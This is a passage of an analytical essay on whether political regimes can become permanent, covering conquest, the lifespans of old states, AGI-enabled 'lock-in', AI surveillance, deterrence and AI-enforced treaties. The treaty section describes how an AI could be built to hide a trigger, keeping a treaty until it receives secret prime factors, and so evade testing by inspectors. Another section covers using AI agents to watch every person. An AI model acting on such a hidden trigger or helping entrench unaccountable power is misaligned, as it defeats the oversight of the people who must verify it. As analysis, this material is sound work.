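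Powerful states have kept invading weak ones but stopped short of annexing them, which is evidence for the norm against conquest. If conquest had simply become too costly, the invasions should have stopped too. Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979, Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda the same year, and the United States and its allies overthrew Saddam Hussein in Iraq in 2003. In each case the regime ended but the country survived. Fazal argues that the norm encouraged this, because a power that can't annex a troublesome neighbour may replace its government instead. The norm is weaker for small pieces of land. Dan Altman, another political scientist, argued in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare but that governments still seized small territories, which was less likely to provoke a full-scale war.

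The decline in conquest therefore protects states better than it protects regimes. It may also be reversible, especially if it depends on one powerful country's willingness to prevent conquest.

Several governments have recently seized territory by force or backed rebels who did. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and tried to take Kyiv. The Ukrainian government survived, although Russia still held about a fifth of the country at the end of 2025. In September 2023 Azerbaijan captured Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-run breakaway republic that no UN member recognised, and the republic's government dissolved itself. Early in 2025 rebels with Rwandan support took Goma and Bukavu, the main cities of the eastern Congo, but the government in Kinshasa stayed in power.

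Other attacks targeted leaders. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, killing many of its senior commanders, and American aircraft struck its nuclear sites. The Islamic Republic survived. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to stand trial, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. At the end of February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In March the clerics who choose the supreme leader picked his son Mojtaba.

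Geddes and colleagues count a coup that replaces a ruler with someone from the same inner circle as a change of leader, not the end of a regime. By that rule, neither the Venezuelan nor the Iranian regime ended when it lost its leader. When outsiders remove only the leader, the rest of the ruling group stays in place, along with its rules for choosing a successor. In Cambodia, Uganda and Iraq, by contrast, invading troops took the capital. Surviving the first months is still limited evidence that a regime will last, because a damaged regime can fall to its own people years later.

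### Long-lived orders and the problem of selection

The table lists some orders that lasted more than five centuries. Several of the dates are conventional, and foreigners interrupted two of the orders. Crusaders held Constantinople from 1204 to 1261, and Italy occupied Ethiopia from 1936 to 1941.

| Order | Dates | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine Empire | 330–1453 | about 1,120 years | An Ottoman army took Constantinople |
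| Republic of Venice | 697–1797 | about 1,100 years | Its Great Council gave up power under threat from Napoleon |
| Holy Roman Empire | 962–1806 | about 840 years | The emperor dissolved it after Napoleon defeated him |
| Ethiopia's Solomonic dynasty | 1270–1974 | about 700 years | Officers deposed the emperor after famine and mutinies |
| Ottoman Empire | about 1300–1922 | about 620 years | Turkish nationalists abolished the sultanate after defeat in the First World War |
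| Joseon Korea | 1392–1910 | about 520 years | Japan annexed it |

Outsiders had a large part in five of these six endings, compared with 18% in the five modern timelines. These six cases were chosen for their long lives, which favors governments that are good at preventing revolt, and those, as noted earlier, tend to fall to foreigners. The higher share therefore needn't mean that foreigners are more dangerous to old orders.

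Outsiders can end a larger share of long-lived states than of states overall, even if every state faces the same external risk. In a simple example, half of all states are badly run and have a 1 in 100 chance each year of ending from internal causes, while the other half are well run and have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Every state also has a 1 in 500 chance each year of being ended by outsiders. Outsiders will then end about 17% of the badly run states and 67% of the well-run ones, or 42% overall. About 22% of the well-run states last 500 years, but only about 0.25% of the badly run ones do. Nearly all the states that last that long are therefore well run, and outsiders will eventually end 66% of them.

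A list of famous orders also leaves out those that haven't ended, such as the papacy and the Japanese imperial house, so it can't show how often long-lived orders fall to any rival. The six endings aren't independent either. Napoleon brought about two of them, and the Ottoman Empire ended during the wave of regime changes after the First World War. These orders had survived many earlier enemies before they met rivals who could mobilise far larger forces. This explanation is different from selection, and both may be right.

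The list is of long-lived states, so it need not conflict with Bennett's finding that all the largest empires collapsed internally. Venice and Joseon Korea were never large enough to be safe from a great power, and Byzantium had shrunk to little more than one city by the time it fell.

### When the recorded cause hides another

None of Russia's eight endings in the table of modern regimes is classed as a defeat in war. Djuve and colleagues classify the fall of the tsar in 1917 as a popular uprising. That is accurate, but the uprising came in the third year of a war that had exhausted the army and the food supply. The fate of other monarchies suggests that the war mattered. The German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman dynasties also lost their thrones after defeat, while the kings of Britain, Belgium, Italy, Romania and Serbia, who were on the winning side, kept theirs. Bulgaria was also defeated,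 but its king abdicated in favour of his son.

Montenegro is an exception among the winners. It fought on the Allied side, but in November 1918, with Serbian and other Allied troops in the country, an assembly voted to join a new kingdom under the Serbian royal family. Djuve and colleagues record this as a change directed from within, but note that historians dispute it because the assembly did not represent Montenegrins broadly. If they had judged that the troops mattered more than the vote, they would have counted the same event as foreign intervention. For such cases, they also keep a second list that allows several causes for one ending.

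The loss of outside support can also be a hidden cause of a regime's fall. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had survived a civil war with Russian and Iranian help, but in December 2024 rebels took Damascus after an offensive of less than two weeks. Researchers counting how regimes end would classify this as an insurgency, but by then Russia was absorbed in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah.

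A count of how states ended can also understate internal causes. It would record Byzantium as conquered, and the Ottoman siege of 1453 did end the empire. But the empire had spent much of the previous century in civil wars, in which rival emperors hired Ottoman troops against each other and so helped the Ottomans gain a foothold in Europe.

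## Would a polity without rivals last indefinitely?

A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign armies to fear and no richer neighbours for its officials to envy, but it could still fall from internal causes. In the example worked out earlier, removing the external hazard completely raises an order's mean life from 188 years to only 300, because the risk from revolts, coups and disputed successions stays the same. A world monopoly could come close to permanence only if something also removed most of the internal causes of collapse, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could do this.

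### The dominant institution

They imagine a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of AI agents that stay loyal to its goals, and tries to keep its coercive power for as long as possible. They argue that nobody on Earth could overthrow such an institution.

The institution first needs a reliable record of its own aims. Past rulers could pass on their aims only through successors or written texts, and successors reinterpret texts. An AI system could hold a founder's aims in far more detail and apply them to cases the founder never considered. If the institution keeps several copies of the record and corrects errors by majority vote among them, the chance that random damage corrupts the record falls exponentially with the number of copies. If it also spreads the copies around the world, along with whatever it would need to rebuild,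 only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

A polity without rivals also needs staff, who can turn against it. Coups by officers and other insiders have been the most common way for regimes to end since 1789. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish rebellions that a regime's essential supporters launch or allow from those that succeed despite the supporters' resistance. If loyal AI agents commanded the army, ran the power stations and did the paperwork, the first kind would disappear. Strikes and mutinies would no longer matter, so opponents could hurt the regime only by taking some action, which it could watch for.

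In the extreme case, the institution would assign one AI agent to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times that year's world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7% of that output. Computing prices have fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, and AGI might also make the world much richer. Watching other AI systems would be harder. An agent might not understand what a more capable system was doing, so the institution would have to own the best AI or ban any better than its own.

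Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would have to stop others from building weapons that could challenge it, and from leaving for parts of space where they could build up a rival. They think it probably wouldn't have to suppress ideas, because a population that can't rebel is no threat, whatever it believes. The exception would be arguments that could corrupt the AI agents themselves.

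| Step | Status | Support or main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One institution has uncontested dominance | Assumed | Feasible if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up |
| It wants to keep power | Assumed | Some past dictators seem to have wanted lasting influence |
| Its AI agents stay loyal | Assumed here, argued for separately | Testing and supervision, though some causes of disloyalty may be unknown |
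| Its aims and records survive | Argued for | Error correction and copies in many places |
| Nobody inside can overthrow it | Argued for | Follows from dominance and loyalty; cyberattack is the main doubt |
| Natural disasters do not end it | Argued for | Copies, and energy sources that don't need sunlight |

The loyalty of AI agents is the step that most needs defending, because agents have to keep learning to do their jobs, and what they learn might change their goals. The institution could often reset agents to a state it has already tested and have less experienced copies supervise them. In hard cases, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask for a ruling. If some question still produced disagreement, a cautious institution could forbid its agents to think about it, or even halt philosophy and technology altogether.

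Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit they can't identify every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant one could do so. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

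They expect a dominant institution to find it easier to make AI loyal, because it can ban competing systems and so use slow, expensive methods to check its own. A government with rivals might have to use faster AI that it understood less well. The assumptions of dominance and loyal AI therefore tend to hold or fail together.

### The older fear of a world state

Immanuel Kant feared that a world state would become a "soulless despotism". Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, finds two reasons for this in his work. People would lose interest in public affairs so remote from their own lives. Rulers would also lose a motive for leaving them free, because a state with rivals needs wealth to defend itself, and Kant thought that wealth required some freedom. However, he thought the despotism would end in anarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*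 (2006), the philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in predicting either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. Of these two outcomes, only the despotism could be permanent.

Caplan thinks a totalitarian world state might avoid collapse because, with no rivals to fall behind, it could let its economy and science stagnate. Stagnation might even help, since officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against dangerous changes. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He acknowledges that these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how much he thinks rivals matter. His estimates also imply that he gives a single world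 state at most a one in five chance of arising.

The law professor Ilya Somin, in an essay for the Cato Institute, adds that nobody could emigrate from a world government. He supposes that a democratic world government has a 1% chance each year of turning into a dictatorship. Over a century, the chance of dictatorship would then be 63%. Somin gives it as 37%, which is the chance that the government stays democratic.

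The correction strengthens Somin's point, but the same compounding applies to dictatorships. If a dictatorship also has a 1% chance each year of becoming democratic, the world will spend about half its time under each system. Dictatorship dominates in the long run only if leaving it is much less likely than entering it. If the yearly chance of entering is 1% and the chance of leaving is 0.01%, the world would be a dictatorship about 99% of the time. The absence of foreign armies and foreign examples is one reason to expect such a gap, and loyal AI police would be another.

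Defenders of world government reply that despots benefit from having foreign enemies. Campbell Craig's *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes the political scientist Daniel Deudney's version of this argument, which is that governments use foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would have no such threats to use. But governments can also use domestic threats. In 1933 Hitler's government blamed communists for a fire in the German parliament building and used the fire to justify suspending civil liberties.

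Deudney also wants a federal republic whose parts restrain one another, and the philosopher Thomas Pogge would divide ultimate authority among several levels of government. Somin doubts that such limits would hold, because the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, especially in crises. If the limits did hold, they would make a world dictatorship less likely but would not shorten the life of the world order. A federation could also use AI agents to protect its constitution from any change its citizens had not voted for.

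The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt goes further than most defenders in *Why a World State is Inevitable*. He argues that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and that increasingly destructive weapons will eventually push states to satisfy this desire under a common authority. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little except death is beyond human choice.

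Wendt expects a world state that recognises its members as equals to be stable, but a world empire that merely conquers them to be unstable in the long run, because the conquered will resist and suppressing them is expensive. The conquerors also gain little satisfaction from the deference of people they despise. Wendt concedes that unequal orders have lasted a long time when subjects feared for their lives or had learned to accept their position.

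AI would weaken both of Wendt's reasons for expecting an empire to fail. Loyal AI agents would make suppression easy, and an AI-run institution might not want anyone's respect. MacAskill thinks a dictator after AGI might not need to suppress anyone, because he could have the next generation designed to approve of him. Wendt's prediction is therefore more convincing for an empire that depends on human soldiers and officials.

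### Does a government need rivals to stay competent?

A reader of *Singleton*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, objected that under a world government, wars between states would become conflicts within one state. Such a government would have to deal with every secessionist movement on Earth, and the largest empires of the past seem to have collapsed from within. *Singleton* suggests studying isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan, or the Roman heartland when its citizens believed that nothing beyond their borders mattered, but says that none fits well because none was a large, modern democracy.

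Qing China may be the best test, because it had no serious foreign enemy between the 1750s and 1840 and let its military spending fall. When the White Lotus rebellion broke out in the interior in 1796, the government spent about eight years and much of its treasury putting it down. The dynasty survived, but it had become worse at dealing with unrest among its own subjects during the decades without serious rivals.

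A polity run by AI might not decay for lack of rivals. Armies and ministries decay in peacetime largely because people run them. Officials take bribes and officers stop training their men, and without an enemy nobody finds out until a revolt. AI agents wouldn't need a war to keep them honest, since the institution could test them in simulated crises as often as it liked. MacAskill adds that at technological maturity no new invention could upset the government's plans. Before then, a dominant institution could slow or stop invention, although if it stopped too early it could never leave Earth. It would also need less competence than a government with rivals, since it would have to outperform only its own subjects.

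This is a strong reply to the kind of decay that weakened the Qing, but a weaker one to mistakes that all the AI agents share. Suppose that an institution keeps a full copy of everything it needs at each of ten sites, and that each site has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being out of action at any given time. The chance that all ten are out at once is then one in a hundred billion billion. But if all ten run the same software, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a flaw permanently disables every site, the institution will last about 10,000 years on average, however many sites it builds.

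Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about weapons, because a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a divided one. Rival states at least make different mistakes. A monopoly could get similar variety by using several independent AI designs, but designs different enough not to share flaws might also come to disagree about what the institution is for, and so become rivals inside the government.

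A polity without rivals could also fail because of its ruler. Longer lives for dictators would not help much by themselves. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, indicates that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that each copy of a human mind would pursue its own happiness. The copies might therefore become rivals. AI agents built to serve a shared goal would avoid this problem, but a ruler who kept the power to change the goal could still dismantle the system, as Gorbachev dismantled the Soviet one. To prevent that, the ruler would have to give up his own control of the system.

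### Asteroids, volcanoes and epidemics

Ord estimates the chance that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000. If that rate continued, the mean wait for such a disaster would be about a million years.

For a government run by people, the danger is greater than this figure suggests, because a disaster can end a regime without ending civilisation. Drought and famine helped to bring down the Ming, although most of their subjects survived. An AI-run polity might be safer than the figure suggests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the main natural threats to be asteroids or comets, supervolcanoes and epidemics. Epidemics wouldn't infect computers. Large impacts and eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years and kills crops, and machines could survive this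 on nuclear power or stored energy. Such a disaster might even strengthen the polity's hold on power, because its human opponents would still need crops to eat.

At Ord's rate, an institution that faced no other dangers would have a 90% chance of lasting a million years if it could survive roughly nine out of ten of the disasters that would wipe out humanity today. That seems achievable for a polity that had prepared for them and could detect and deflect asteroids. Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun brightens, so a polity would have to leave Earth to last longer.

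### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years. In that time they find ways to secure their power for another 20 years, then use the 20 to secure 40 more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a similar process and explain that it makes lock-in easier to start because a government can spread out the cost, improve its technology along the way and put off deciding exactly which values to preserve.

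Whether the process leads to permanence depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The table assumes that this risk is 5% over the first ten years and that each later period is twice as long as the one before.

| Time passed | Risk stays at 5% every ten years | Risk is 5% in each period, however long | Risk halves with each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 310 years | 20% | 77% | 91% |
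| 10,230 years | practically 0% | 60% | 90% |
| 1.3 million years | practically 0% | 42% | 90% |

The percentages are chances of still being in power. A government that learns nothing from its time in office will be gone within a few centuries. One that keeps the risk at 5% per period has a fair chance of lasting a million years, but its chances keep shrinking towards zero. The chance levels off only in the last column, because the risks of all future periods add up to a small total. The record of premodern states shows no sign of such a process, since their risk of ending rose for two centuries and then stayed high. MacAskill's case for such a process therefore rests on what AGI would add.

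AGI might also give rulers a motive to start building strong defences. If it greatly speeds up research and politics, people in power could face as much upheaval in a few years as earlier rulers faced in a lifetime, and they might build these defences simply to survive. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that extending the protection much further could take few additional resources once the basic systems were in place. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity.

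He uses a world government as his example, but notes that the process could begin in a single country. That country could have AI agents enforce its constitution at home, and the result could last indefinitely if it later dominated the world or held a stable share of power. He suggests that the American founders may already have done something like this. Their liberal values have lasted for about 250 years in modified form, and could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into AI-run institutions.

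A government doesn't have to defeat its rivals before it removes its internal dangers, but while rivals remain, it controls only part of its own risk. Even with no internal dangers left, it would have to use the time it had gained either to defeat its rivals or to deter them from attacking.

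## Could several powers each stay unchanged behind a stable balance?

A government may be safe without being able to defeat its rivals, as long as they can't defeat it either. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), three dictatorships are balanced in this way and fight one another forever without changing.

### Orwell's three superstates

The map came from the American writer James Burnham, whose *The Managerial Revolution* predicted that three great states would form around the industrial centres of Europe, Asia and America, and would probably be unable to conquer one another completely. Two months after Hiroshima, Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb* explained how the new weapon might make such a division permanent. Cheap weapons such as the musket had given rebels and small nations a chance. Building the bomb seemed to take an industrial effort that only three or four countries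 could manage, so it would strengthen a few governments against everyone else. If those governments tacitly agreed never to use it on one another, Orwell could see little that would upset the balance except slow shifts in population.

In the novel's account, which Caplan went through passage by passage on Econlib in 2021, even two of the three powers together could not conquer the third, because each has its own protection. Eurasia has vast territory, Oceania has two oceans, and Eastasia has a large and industrious population. Each produces almost everything it needs. They fight with few soldiers over thinly defended regions near the equator and the North Pole, and the fighting does not endanger their capitals.

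The war's main effects are at home. It uses up goods that might otherwise make ordinary people comfortable enough to question their rulers, and it keeps party members frightened and obedient. Since no state can lose, each government can let industry decay and deny plain facts, provided its weapons stay level with its rivals'. Living conditions are much the same in all three states, so a traveller would find nothing to envy. Orwell compares the superstates to three sheaves of corn that prop one another up. An essay in Mises Daily treats this perpetual cold war as the key to how they control their subjects.

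Caplan's dilemma does not arise in Orwell's world, because no neighbour is richer or freer. But the balance depends on all three governments stagnating together without any agreement to do so. If one resumed serious weapons research, it could break the balance.

Caplan accepts that foreign enemies help dictators but rejects Orwell's explanation. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 5*, he dismisses as silly the idea that comfort makes people think for themselves, and points out that a government with surplus goods could cut their prices. He argues that war helps because fear unites people and excuses repression, as fear of invasion did under Stalin. When a reader replied that people tire of wars, as Americans did of the war in Iraq, Caplan agreed in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part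 5*, and thought a dictator would do better to alternate long periods of suspicion with occasional alarms.

Caplan finds the novel's nuclear history the least plausible part. The superstates fight a nuclear war in the 1950s and stop when their rulers realise that a few more bombs would end organised society. In another Econlib post, he doubts that leaders reckless enough to start such a war would stop in time. He argues that the first to propose a truce would look like a traitor, and the enemy would take the offer as weakness.

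The actual Cold War also differed from Orwell's. It had two main blocs with a real ideological difference, and the Soviet bloc grew, gaining about twenty-five countries by Caplan's count between 1945 and 1989 before it fell apart. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) notes that Orwell did not consider what would happen if a superstate collapsed. The Soviet Union dissolved without a foreign attack, while it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. The balance had protected the country from its enemies but not the regime from its own leaders. Orwell himself had predicted in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946) that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish, because slavery could no longer support a stable society.

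### When holding ground costs less than taking it

Governments that arm for protection often frighten their neighbours, who then arm as well. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In the 1970s Robert Jervis explained that its severity varies from period to period, depending in large part on whether a dollar spent on attack can overcome a dollar spent on defence.

Suppose a state can offset $100 of a rival's new forces by spending $50. If one side adds $100, the other adds $50, the first responds with $25, and the race dies out after the two have spent about $200 in total. If offsetting $100 took $150 instead, the responses would be $150, $225, $338 and so on, and the race would end only in exhaustion or war.

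Jervis also asked whether striking first gives a country an advantage. When it does, a government that expects war can't safely wait, even if it would prefer peace. Leaders can misjudge this. By 1914, Bismarck's quick victories had convinced most European governments that attackers had the advantage, so they hurried to attack. But trenches and machine guns favored defenders, and the attackers suffered enormous losses.

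Critics complained that this theory had no agreed definition or measure of the offence–defence balance. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann defined it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. With a ratio of 3, a state is safe from any rival with less than three times its military resources. If several equal powers share the world, each can be sure of surviving an attack by all the others only if the ratio exceeds the number of others. Orwell's three superstates need a ratio above 2, and five equal powers need one above 4.

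Readers of Caplan's posts disagreed about whether three powers would stay at three if the ratio were lower. One thought that two of them would eventually crush the third. Another replied that the weaker of the two victors would then have to face the stronger one alone, so it would change sides before the war was won. This incentive may preserve a balance for some time, but it relies on every government judging well in every crisis.

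Most writers on the subject expect defence-dominance to bring peace. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, argues that a weapon's effect depends on where armies use it, since an army that can cross a plain in a week may be unable to cross a sea. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a formal model to find that states do best when defenders have a large advantage, because attacks are then difficult and small forces are enough to deter them.

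No strong defensive advantage has lasted. Attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay on path-dependence that this pattern would stop at technological maturity. If defenders still had a strong advantage then, powers might trade territory or give it away, but nobody could seize it, so the first division of territory would shape everything that followed. He thinks this is most plausible between star systems.

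The balance would first have to survive every invention made before maturity. Suppose that one major military invention in twenty gives attackers a decisive advantage. If a major invention arrives every thirty years, the balance will last about 600 years on average. If a hundred remain to be made, the chance that none of them gives attackers a decisive advantage is only about 0.6%, whether they take three thousand years or, with AGI, a few decades. A temporary loss of the defensive advantage might not be fatal, because defenders could recover it before anyone attacked. But even if defenders have the advantage at maturity, today's powers may not last until then.

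Defence-dominance would also do more to keep borders fixed than to keep regimes in power. It stops conquest and makes military rivalry cheaper, but rulers would still face neighbours who financed their opponents or lived better.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons are the nearest real test, although they protect a country by deterring attacks rather than blocking them. A government that owns them still can't stop most incoming missiles, but some of its own weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive to destroy the attacker.

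Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki in 1945. No two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war, and no foreign army has overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state. Caplan considers "no one invades a nuclear power" a leading law of modern geopolitics, and is amazed that more governments haven't acquired the bomb.

Nuclear deterrence protects a regime's survival much more reliably than its borders. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Pakistani troops occupied Indian-held heights in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. Ukrainian forces held part of Russia's Kursk region for months after August 2024. None of these attackers could hope to take the capital, and none of the defending governments thought the loss worth a nuclear war.

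The nuclear balance has come close to failing several times. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and aides activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

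If each of these four incidents had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in nuclear war, they alone imply an average risk of about 1 in 190 a year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. For the average to be as low as 1 in 1,000, each incident's chance would have to be about 1 in 50. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Optimists can point out that somebody checked and stopped in every case.

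The absence of a nuclear war since 1949 is only weak evidence that a balance could last for eight centuries, and almost no evidence about longer periods. If the yearly risk was 1 in 1,000, the world had a 93% chance of getting through those 77 years without one. If it was 1 in 100, the chance was still 46%.

### North Korea behind its shield

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, already longer than the Communist Party ruled Russia. North Korea follows the closed strategy that Caplan expected to fail in the long run. State shops sell radios that receive only government stations, and under a 2020 law, people who distribute South Korean films can be sentenced to death. The economy has fallen far behind the South's, where average income is nearly thirty times higher by the Bank of Korea's estimates.

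Caplan's dilemma implies that a gap this large should eventually invite an invasion, but he now says that nuclear weapons let the Kims ignore world opinion however backward their country becomes. What happened to Libya and Iran supports him. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. Iran had no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and 2026.

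But North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, so for 58 of its 78 years something else kept invaders out. Chinese troops saved the regime in 1950, and China has been bound by treaty to defend it since 1961. North Korean artillery can also hit Seoul. The regime still depends on China for most of its trade, so it is much more isolated from foreign ideas than from foreign support.

The demonstration effect has been weaker than Caplan's theory suggests. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 3*, he argues that the rulers of a country as large as Oceania could ignore richer neighbours, but that a Luxembourg much poorer than the countries around it would be unstable. North Korea is small and borders one of the world's richest countries. Its ruler, Kim Jong Un, saw a prosperous democracy for himself when he went to school in Switzerland,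 yet he has tightened controls on foreign culture.

Family succession may explain this. One of Caplan's readers suggested on Econlib that a founder who trusts his son can pick and train an heir as brutal as himself, which Soviet leaders could not do. Caplan thinks the opposite is more likely in general, because hereditary rulers do not have to win a ruthless contest, and more of them give up power peacefully. Two successions in one family are too few to settle the question, but the case shows that a poor and closed regime can survive for generations beside a rich one if nobody dares to invade it.

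### The arithmetic of many pairs

A balance gets more dangerous as the number of powers grows, because any two of them can go to war. Among *n* powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five powers make ten. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a war that ends at least one of the two regimes, the yearly risk for all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. The balance would last about 1,000 years on average, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be exp(−10), about 1 in 22,000.

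| Powers | Pairs | Mean life of the balance | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 3 | 3 | about 3,300 years | 74% | 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 years | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 9 | 36 | about 280 years | 3% | practically 0 |

The last row has as many powers as there are nuclear-armed states today, but it overstates their risk of war, since pairs such as Britain and France are very unlikely to fight. The table also treats the pairs as independent, though a war between two powers tends to draw in others, which makes wars fewer but worse. With five powers, each one is safer than the balance as a whole, because it belongs to only four of the ten pairs. Its yearly risk of war is at most 1 in 2,500, at least until the first war leaves a stronger winner.

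To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, five powers would need a risk of about 1 in 95 million a year for each pair. The nuclear record gives no evidence that people can keep the risk that low. The risk could instead keep falling, in which case, as with lock-in escape velocity, the outcome depends on how fast it falls.

Suppose the total risk of the balance failing starts at 1 in 1,000 a year and halves every century. The risks of all future centuries add up to 0.2, so the balance has about an 82% chance of never failing. If the risk instead fell more slowly, to 1 in 2,000 a year after a thousand years and 1 in 11,000 after ten thousand, the risks would add up without limit. The balance would have a 9% chance of lasting 10,000 years and only a 0.1% chance of lasting a million.

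The faster decline would require several conditions to hold at once. Weapons research would have to end or stop producing surprises. False alarms would have to become rarer every century and never level off at a small constant rate. No power could outgrow the others by more than the defensive advantage allows, and AI may make this condition hard to meet. No power could collapse in a way that tempted its neighbours to intervene. Every new government, including any with a ruler like Hitler, would have to prefer keeping the balance to gambling on overturning it. Human institutions have never met this last condition for long, so much of the case for a permanent balance depends on humans no longer making that decision.

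### Treaties that AI systems enforce

Rivals sometimes fight although both would prefer a deal, because neither can be sure the other will keep it. Suppose two powers hold 50 units of wealth each, but one is growing and will be able to claim 70 of the 100 in twenty years. A war now would destroy 20 units and give each side an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each can expect 40 from fighting. The declining power can expect only 30 if it waits. The rising power would willingly promise it 45, which would leave both better off than a war, but in twenty years nothing will stop the rising power from taking 70. The declining power knows this, so it attacks. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem.

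In Forethought's study of lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI could let a rising power make a promise its successors could not break, though they call the idea speculative. The two governments would jointly design AI systems whose goal was to uphold the compromise, and give them enough military strength to enforce it. MacAskill describes a version without a separate enforcer, in which every police and military AI and robot in both countries has the treaty built into its goals, so none of them would carry out an order to attack in breach of it.

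Each side would have to verify that the other had declared all its armed AI systems, with none hidden in a bunker or planned for a secret factory, and that the declared systems had the agreed goals. It would also have to keep checking, because engineers could retrain a system after the inspectors left.

Inspectors could test an AI's goals by running copies of it through thousands of simulated crises, including ones in which breaking the treaty would be advantageous. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that some situations are hard to simulate, and that an AI might recognise them and misbehave only then. They give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone, including the AI, can check the two factors by multiplying them, but no inspector could find them to use in a test. A government that had chosen the primes in secret could therefore build an AI that kept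 the treaty until somebody sent it the factors.

Testing therefore isn't enough, and inspectors would have to examine the AI's internal computations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually build highly transparent AGI if it chose its designs partly for this purpose and spent heavily on analysis. But their estimate is for an institution checking its own AI, whereas a treaty partner would have to check a rival's. Studying a military AI closely would also reveal how to defeat it. Governments might avoid this by building the treaty systems together from the start, or by using AI inspectors that report only whether a system passed and then have their memories erased.

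Under a treaty like this, five powers with one enforcement system would no longer face ten separate risks of war, but they would all share the danger, described earlier, of a flaw in common software. If the system failed at the same illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the arrangement would last ten times as long on average as the unaided balance in the table, but it would still be far from permanent. It would also be hard to call it a balance, because an enforcer able to defeat any of the signatories would meet the definition of a world monopoly, even if its only job were to keep the peace. In MacAskill's version, nobody stands above the governments, but their armies would all be bound by the same text on this one subject.

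### Can rivals keep their values while they compete?

Even if no power ever conquered another, competition might change them all. The economist Robin Hanson regards the present as a brief, rich interlude in which people can keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive or multiply, and he expects competition to bring their descendants back to ones that do. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, uses the term "value erosion" for the danger that when something people value makes them less competitive, those who give it up gain on those who don't. In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether decent societies could compete with beings that wanted only to expand.

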